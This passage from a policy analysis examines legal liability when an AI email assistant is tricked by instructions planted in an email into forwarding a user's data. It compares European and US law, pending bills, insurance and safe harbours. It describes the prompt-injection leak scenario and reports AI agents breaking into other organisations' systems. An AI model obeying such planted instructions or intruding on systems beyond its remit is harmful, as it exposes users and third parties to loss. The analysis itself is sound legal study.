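The burden is also very uneven. In an analysis by the research firm Cyentia Institute, reported in Claims Journal (2020), the largest companies lost a negligible fraction of their revenue in a typical incident, while businesses earning less than 100,000 dollars a year would probably lose a quarter of theirs.

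Some studies find that companies respond to breach notification laws. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after the laws passed, and that investors then demanded a lower return for holding their shares, presumably because they saw less risk. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, companies also began to hold more cash, and those that suffered a breach cut their investment. The threat of having to disclose a breach seems to have some effect, but a smaller one than legislators hoped.

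### What European regulators have done so far

Fines could make up for missing compensation claims, because a regulator can impose one without 100,000 people coming forward. But no European regulator appears to have fined an AI provider specifically for a leak through an assistant. The nearest case is Italy's 15 million euro fine on OpenAI, which was partly for failing to report a breach, and a court in Rome annulled that fine.

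In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that Italy's decision against OpenAI was the only final decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling against Italy may leave no authority able to punish what OpenAI did before its Irish office was recognised, because they doubt that Ireland can judge conduct that ended before the office existed. They add that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation by a dozen authorities, could in theory stop every pending fine by opening an office in the EU.

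The Italian Data Protection Authority announced in May 2025 that it had also fined the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika 5 million euros. The infringements the EDPB lists for that case concern the legal basis for using the data, transparency, data minimisation and the design of the service, but not security, which Article 32 covers.

Fines for ordinary breaches are a better guide to what a leak might cost. In November 2026 Italy fined the telephone company Wind Tre 1.7 million euros for breaches that exposed the data of 365,000 customers (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers*). The attackers used fake technical support calls and 2 million automated requests, and got the payment details of 41,359 people. The fine was less than 5 euros per customer. Britain fined Capita about 2 pounds per person affected and Advanced about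 39. Even at the highest of these rates, the provider in version A would pay about 3.9 million pounds for leaking the data of all 100,000 users, far below 13.3 million dollars.

Regulators impose large fines, but companies often pay them late or not at all. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises most of the big American technology companies in Europe, has imposed about 4.5 billion euros in fines. Companies had paid barely 20 million of that by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that a 403 million euro fine on Google that month came from an investigation that began in 2020. Delay makes a fine cheaper. If the provider expects to pay 13.3 million dollars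 in six years and could earn 8 per cent a year on the money until then, the fine costs it only 8.4 million in today's terms.

European regulators have announced 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines since 2018, and courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40 per cent of that amount, according to PPC Land (2026). Only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were probably minor complaints that didn't deserve one, but a rate this low may still weaken a company's incentive to prevent leaks.

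In September 2026 Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, received its first report of a breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent had changed personal data and opened invoices, according to Constantin's *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (2026). On 1 December the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, said it was paying closer attention to companies and public bodies that unintentionally process personal data through publicly available AI tools, after receiving many breach reports (*Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, 2026). It is focusing on the organisations that use the tools, not those that make them.

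Rules that apply before any harm occurs could fill some of the gap, but the AI Act will do little for now. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, which many agents are not. They add that legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also doubt that governments can easily pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

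### Reputation, customers and quiet pressure

Providers have reasons besides legal liability to prevent leaks. A developer that wants people to hand over their inboxes has to convince them that it's safe. Developers publish how often planted instructions fool their models, and those rates have fallen quickly. This is the strongest evidence for these other reasons, because fear of damages can hardly be the main cause of the decline when no court appears to have ruled on such a leak.

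Business customers can put more pressure on a provider than consumers can. If 19 employers like Ana's left for a year, the provider would lose about 13.7 million dollars in revenue, enough to justify the safeguard. In version A, more than 55,000 of the 100,000 subscribers would have to leave to have the same effect. The real numbers would be higher, since a provider with fewer customers also has lower running costs. Employers also have lawyers who ask about security before signing. But customers can only react to leaks they hear about, so the threat to a provider's reputation depends on detection as much as the threat of lawsuits does.

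Regulators can also get companies to change their products without fining them. When Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause training its models on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. It also went to court to stop X from doing something similar with its chatbot, Grok, and X gave in. In November 2026 X also paused training its models on other people's information collected by its agent, Grok Bot, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

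The Irish Data Protection Commission describes this way of working in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies come to it voluntarily before a launch, and it tries to influence the design while changes are still easy to make. On 4 December 2026 it announced that several companies had dropped plans to train their models on private messages that agents can reach (*DPC statement on AI agents* (2026)). The statement mentions people who write to someone without knowing that the recipient's agent can read their messages, as Ana's brother did.

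This kind of pressure works faster than fines. A suspension costs the provider in version A $2 million a month from the first day, while a fine has to wait for a court to confirm it. But these interventions were about training, legal grounds and transparency, and none made a provider add a confirmation step or limit what an assistant can send. They also create no precedent, so other companies don't learn what the law requires.

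### Could heavier liability do harm?

A provider considers the benefits of its service only to the extent that customers pay for them. If each user in version A gets 100 dollars a year of value beyond the subscription price, users together gain 10 million dollars a year. A provider that fears lawsuits might withdraw the service to avoid 1 million dollars of remaining expected harm, leaving everyone worse off.

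This danger is greatest when liability exceeds the harm. California's fixed damages could reach $79.9 million for 100,000 users, about four times the $20 million in the example. A provider that expected to pay the maximum would spend up to $12 million a year on a safeguard that prevents $3 million of harm, or would stop letting its assistant send email. Heavy liability may also give American companies a reason to keep fewer logs, because missing records make it harder for victims to prove their claims. The GDPR discourages this by making companies prove that their security was adequate.

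Paying for the actual harm would have a much smaller effect. The safeguard and the remaining expected harm together cost 3 million dollars a year, or 2.50 dollars a month per user. A provider could add that to a 20-dollar subscription without losing many customers. A small company would find this harder because it would have to spread the cost of much the same safeguard over fewer subscribers. Ryan Calo also told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security, even if courts refuse to impose strict liability. At present, over-deterrence looks like a risk only in a few American cases with fixed damages.

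### Deployers

Large deployers in Europe probably have enough reason to use the controls they have. Regulators and claimants would both be likely to pursue Ana's employer, which would still pay most of the cost of a $2 million leak after collecting what the provider owes under a standard contract. Precautions such as keeping the assistant out of sensitive mailboxes cost little by comparison. An American employer has weaker reasons, which depend heavily on the state, though it would still have to pay for investigators and notification letters.

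Deployers can't do much about the model or the software. Holding deployers liable makes these safer only if they refuse to buy unsafe products, and they don't have good information for that choice. Making deployers pay more would therefore achieve less than the legal theory suggests.

A serious leak could ruin a small deployer, such as a dentist with four employees, but that threat may not make a business careful if it has never had a leak and doesn't think about the risk. A bankrupt business also can't pay for the harm. The many breach reports in Denmark suggest that ignorance is a real problem. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), a study of hiring after breaches, cites earlier research showing that preventive security spending is cheaper and more effective, yet most companies that spend at all do so too late or too little. A higher penalty doesn't help a dentist who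 has never heard of planted instructions, but a safe default setting, which only the provider can supply, does.

### Providers and model developers

The provider of a consumer assistant has the most control over whether it leaks, and in most places the law alone doesn't give it enough reason to prevent leaks. Europe's rules are strong, but if a leak affects 100,000 users and only one in a hundred claims 100 euros, the provider pays 100,000 euros, and regulators' fines have seldom come close to making up for the missing claims. In the United States, the provider risks large payouts mainly in California, and often only after it has tried to move the dispute to arbitration.

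For the largest providers, competition and the need for trust probably provide much of the incentive to prevent leaks that the law does not. They also have business customers to keep, money to pay judgments, and regulators who watch them closely. The risk is greater with small providers that sell cheap assistants to consumers, because they have little reputation to lose and few assets, and regulators may not know about them.

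A developer that sells only the model has even less legal reason to prevent leaks, because the deployer's customers can rarely hold it liable and its contract limits what the deployer can recover. Its main incentive is commercial, since deployers want models that resist planted instructions and can compare published test results. But this rewards doing well on those tests, and leaks also depend on how the model works inside a particular product.

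In version C, almost nothing pushes anyone to prevent the leak. The volunteers who wrote the free software earn nothing and owe nothing, the model developer never sees how Ana has set up her laptop, and Ana doesn't know that the default settings are dangerous. The volunteers may still fix the problem because they care about their work, and many open-source projects have good security for that reason, but the law gives them no financial incentive to do so.

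## Which changes to the rules have been proposed, and whom would they make pay?

Most proposals to change these rules come from people worried about problems other than leaked mailboxes, such as chatbots that harm children or agents that break into other companies' computers. But several of the bills below would change who pays for Ana's leak, sometimes in ways their sponsors probably didn't intend. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

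### The directive the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. Claimants would still have had to show that a company was at fault, but the directive would have made it easier to prove that the fault caused the AI system's behavior, which is very hard for an outsider to do.

A court would have presumed that link if the company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the damage. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class, which probably include an email assistant, the court would have presumed the link only if it also found the link excessively difficult to prove.

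If the provider in version A carelessly left out the confirmation step, the court could presume that the omission caused the email to go out. The provider would then have to prove otherwise, for instance with logs showing that Ana approved every message without reading it. But in versions A and B, Ana and her brother already have a better claim under the GDPR, which requires the controller to prove that its security was adequate.

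The directive could have added more in version C, where the GDPR probably gives them no claim over the forwarding. It let national law decide which kinds of damage to compensate. French law compensates almost any loss caused by someone's fault, including distress, while German law rarely compensates a purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Even in France, the brother would have had to show what the model developer did wrong, and the developer would have blamed the program on Ana's laptop. The presumption would seldom have helped him against Ana, because it covered private users only if they had interfered with the system's operation or failed to control it when they should have.

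The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying that it foresaw no agreement. Critics mainly objected that the directive would add another layer of rules before anyone knew how well the AI Act and the new product liability directive worked. But those laws don't provide compensation for stolen money or lost privacy, so the proposal overlapped with them less than it appeared to. A 2024 study for the European Parliament had recommended extending the proposal to software in general.

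### American bills that treat AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue over harm caused by those systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Claimants could sue over careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Claimants would still have to prove their case, but a breach of a safety law would count as a defect. The bill's definition of harm seems broad enough to cover financial loss and distress, which American product liability mostly leaves out.

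In version A, the provider would pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that in version B, the employer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This is almost the reverse of Europe, where the brother would claim against the employer first. A separate title of the bill, on "unconscionable" limits on liability, could remove the 240-dollar cap from Ana's subscription. A court would be less likely to find the employer's 720,000-dollar cap unconscionable, because two businesses agreed to it.

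The bill is loosely drafted, as Version C shows. It defines a developer to include anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a product for others to use, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A deployer includes anyone who uses the product for personal purposes. Under a literal reading, the volunteers who wrote the free software are developers and Ana is a deployer, so her brother could try to sue all of them. Congress could fix this by exempting non-commercial software, as the EU did.

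The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg thinks may be unfair to defendants. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which takes the defence side in product cases, objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but there is no sign of a vote. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, doesn't pass it.

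State legislators could instead adopt a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill treats the most powerful "frontier" models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It also lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and voids business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. In version B, that would cancel any promise by the employer to repay such a developer for victims' claims.

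This is the only proposal here that clearly targets the model developer in version C. The developer would still count as the manufacturer unless somebody had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model, and connecting a model to a mail program doesn't alter it. Ana and her brother might still lose, because the bill builds on existing state law, which often doesn't allow compensation for purely financial losses.

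Model developers can object that they would pay for other companies' design choices, such as leaving out a confirmation step. The institute answers that each company would pay in proportion to its contribution to the harm. That works if all the companies are solvent, but in version C the volunteers have no money, so the model developer could end up paying their share too.

The institute's separate model bill on strict liability covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not reach Ana's leak.

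### Liability for what agents do to outsiders

Two further proposals followed the news that AI companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ana's brother is such a third party. If the draft covers leaks as well as break-ins, he could sue the provider in version A, and probably the model developer in versions B and C, without having to sue his sister or her employer.

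Hawley's other bill, which he planned in late September, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced it. The bill would probably do little for Ana, because it is about hacking and because recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness.

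The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for stricter rules by comparing AI agents to employees. In an article quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. The comparison is less helpful for leaks caused by planted instructions, because a company is normally liable only when its employee was at fault, and an employee deceived by a very convincing email may not have been. To cover every such leak, a legislature would have to go further and adopt strict liability, which doesn't require fault.

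### A fixed price for each person's data

California already lets people claim a fixed sum for some leaks. In 2018, after criminals had stolen data about some 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have gone further, but Congress never passed it. A credit bureau that leaked data would have owed 100 dollars per person for the first item of personal information and 50 dollars for each further item, whether or not it had been careless. The total would have been capped at half of the bureau's yearly revenue, and half of the money would have gone to the victims.

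Suppose Congress applied the same rule to AI assistants, and the flaw in version A exposed three items about each of the 100,000 users:

| Step | Sum in dollars |
|---|---|
| Penalty per user (100 + 50 + 50) | 200 |
| Penalty for 100,000 users | 20,000,000 |
| Limit (half of 24 million in revenue) | 12,000,000 |
| Share for the victims | 6,000,000 |
| Average payment to each user | 60 |

The provider would owe slightly less than the 13.3 million dollars at which the safeguard in the previous section pays for itself. Legal fees and lost customers would probably make up the difference. But Ana would still bear 240 dollars of her 300-dollar loss, so the rule would do more to prevent leaks than to compensate her.

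In version B, the legislature would have to choose whether to penalize the provider or the employer. Penalizing the provider makes more sense because the provider can fix the flaw for every customer, but the law would also have to bar it from passing the penalty back to the employer by contract. In version C, nobody would pay because the data was on Ana's own laptop.

One objection to a fixed penalty is that it discourages companies from looking for leaks and reporting them, since a company that never finds or reports a leak pays nothing. The Warren and Warner bill dealt with this by doubling the penalty per person for late notice or very poor security, and raising the limit to three quarters of revenue. In version A that would be 18 million dollars. This threat only works if the regulator can learn of the leak without the company reporting it.

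### Compulsory insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and to require them to have insurance. Operators would have owed up to 2 million euros for death or injury, and up to 1 million for damaged property or serious non-material harm that led to a financial loss. The Commission instead proposed the milder AI Liability Directive and planned to reconsider strict liability and insurance after five years, but it withdrew the directive before then.

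An email assistant would not have been on the Parliament's high-risk list. If a legislature added it, the provider would need insurance in version A, and both the employer and the provider would need it in version B. In version C, Ana controls the system, so she would have to insure it, much as drivers insure their cars. Few people who install free software would buy insurance, and nobody would check whether they had.

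Compulsory insurance is most useful when the provider could not pay for a leak itself. In the previous section's example, an insurer that had to cover the full harm could offer a discount of up to 3 million dollars a year for the safeguard, which costs 2 million. But an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If victims recover only a small part of the harm, the discount shrinks below the cost of the safeguard, and the provider won't buy it. Compulsory insurance therefore needs stronger liability rules too.

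Insurers may also be unable to set sensible prices. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so records of past losses quickly go out of date. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If insurers refused to cover assistants, a duty to insure them would amount to a ban on them. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on tests of how an agent performs now, which could include its resistance to planted instructions.

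### A safe harbour for careful companies

A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets a condition set in advance. Ohio already gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised security framework, and Jim Dempsey's proposal for software makers also includes a safe harbour. Since 2025, Texas has protected small businesses with a suitable security programme from punitive damages after a breach.

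U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in 2025 to shield AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly, according to NBC News. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about their models, but they would not have to meet a security standard. If Ana worked for a law firm, the bill might leave the firm to pay for a leak that only the developer could have prevented.

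A safe harbour designed for assistants could require the Rule of 2, or confirmation before the assistant sends anything to a new address. In version A, a provider that met the standard would pay nothing for a leak, and Ana and her brother would bear their losses. The same would happen in version B if both companies complied. The outcome in version C would hardly change, since the volunteers pay nothing now.

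The argument for a safe harbour is that it tells companies exactly which precautions to take. Complying would remove all their liability, so the safeguard would be worth buying even if enforcement were too weak for strict liability to work. But the standard could soon be out of date, because defences can improve quickly. OpenAI's failure rate for planted instructions fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent within months. A legislature could let victims rebut the defence by showing that a company had ignored a newer, affordable measure. The defence would then be less certain but would still reward the right precautions.

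### A duty to reveal flaws

Existing breach laws require notice when data leaks, and the Cyber Resilience Act also requires it when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. If a researcher finds that a hidden command can make Ana's assistant forward mail, but nobody has used the command yet, the provider usually doesn't have to tell her or her employer.

American proposals have concentrated on incidents. A House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers of frontier models to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one American aviation uses for safety reports. The Institute for Law & AI recommends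 that Congress require developers to test for unexpected abilities and to monitor and report harm after release. According to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), the president's AI task force demanded on 9 October that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

None of these clearly covers a flaw that hasn't yet harmed anyone. A duty to reveal such flaws would cost the provider little directly, but it would affect who pays later. If the provider in version B warned the employer on Monday and the employer left automatic sending on for a month, the employer would have trouble proving that its security was adequate. If the provider said nothing, that would be strong evidence against it. In version A, a warning could let Ana disconnect her mailbox, but it should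 not make her responsible if she missed it among other notices. In version C, the volunteers could post a warning, though they may have no list of users to send it to.

The strongest objection is that announcing a flaw teaches criminals how to use it. Security researchers already address this by telling the maker privately and publishing after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. Deployers could immediately receive instructions for limiting the danger, without details of the trick. This approach works less well for planted instructions, because nobody can fully repair the underlying weakness, so the duty would have to cover specific tricks. Small deployers may also ignore the warnings, since a dentist who receives forty a year will probably read few.

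### The case for leaving it to the courts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with AI harm without special liability rules. Its main reason was that the common law, which judges develop case by case, has adapted to new technologies before, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Roll Call reports that the American law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing much the same about US law, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland.

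There are good reasons for this view. Legislators writing a detailed rule in 2022 would have had chatbots in mind, whereas a court can consider the actual assistant and what a careful company would have done. The negligence standard also becomes stricter as companies learn more about the risks. Ryan Calo told the news agency AFP that the first company whose agent breaks into a computer can point to the lack of precedent, but that later ones can't, because such incidents are now easier to foresee.

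But judges can only develop the law if cases reach them. Hugging Face decided not to sue, the families in the main chatbot case settled, and almost nobody will pay a lawyer to bring a 300-dollar claim. Courts also don't normally create fixed damages or requirements to carry insurance. In England, strict liability generally applies only when the AI is part of a physical product, and changing that would probably take legislation. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the product liability rules.

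The case for waiting is fairly good for versions A and B in Europe, because the GDPR already assigns responsibility and puts the burden of proof on the controller. The case is much weaker for small losses in the United States and for version C everywhere.

### Washington against the states

American states have passed most of the existing AI laws, and some in Congress want to override them. The Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Rozen's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let them keep regulating how people use AI. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*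 (2026) that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to protect people. The draft's supporters can reply that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, which matters most to small companies.

Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. They had published no text as of mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI laws but may leave general consumer protection law largely intact, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).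 The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

California's fixed damages would probably survive the House draft, because they apply to leaks of any kind, not just those involving AI. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would be less likely to survive, because it is about model developers. AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, is somewhere in between, because it applies only to AI but covers people who use it as well as those who develop it.

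The most important proposal for Ana may be the White House legislative framework's recommendation that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, as reported by The Fulcrum. A provider would argue that a stranger who plants instructions in an email is such a third party. If Congress adopted the rule without defining misuse and courts accepted that argument, Ana and her brother would bear their own losses in version A. In version B the employer might have to pay for a flaw it could not repair, and in version C the rule would protect the model developer, the only company left to sue.
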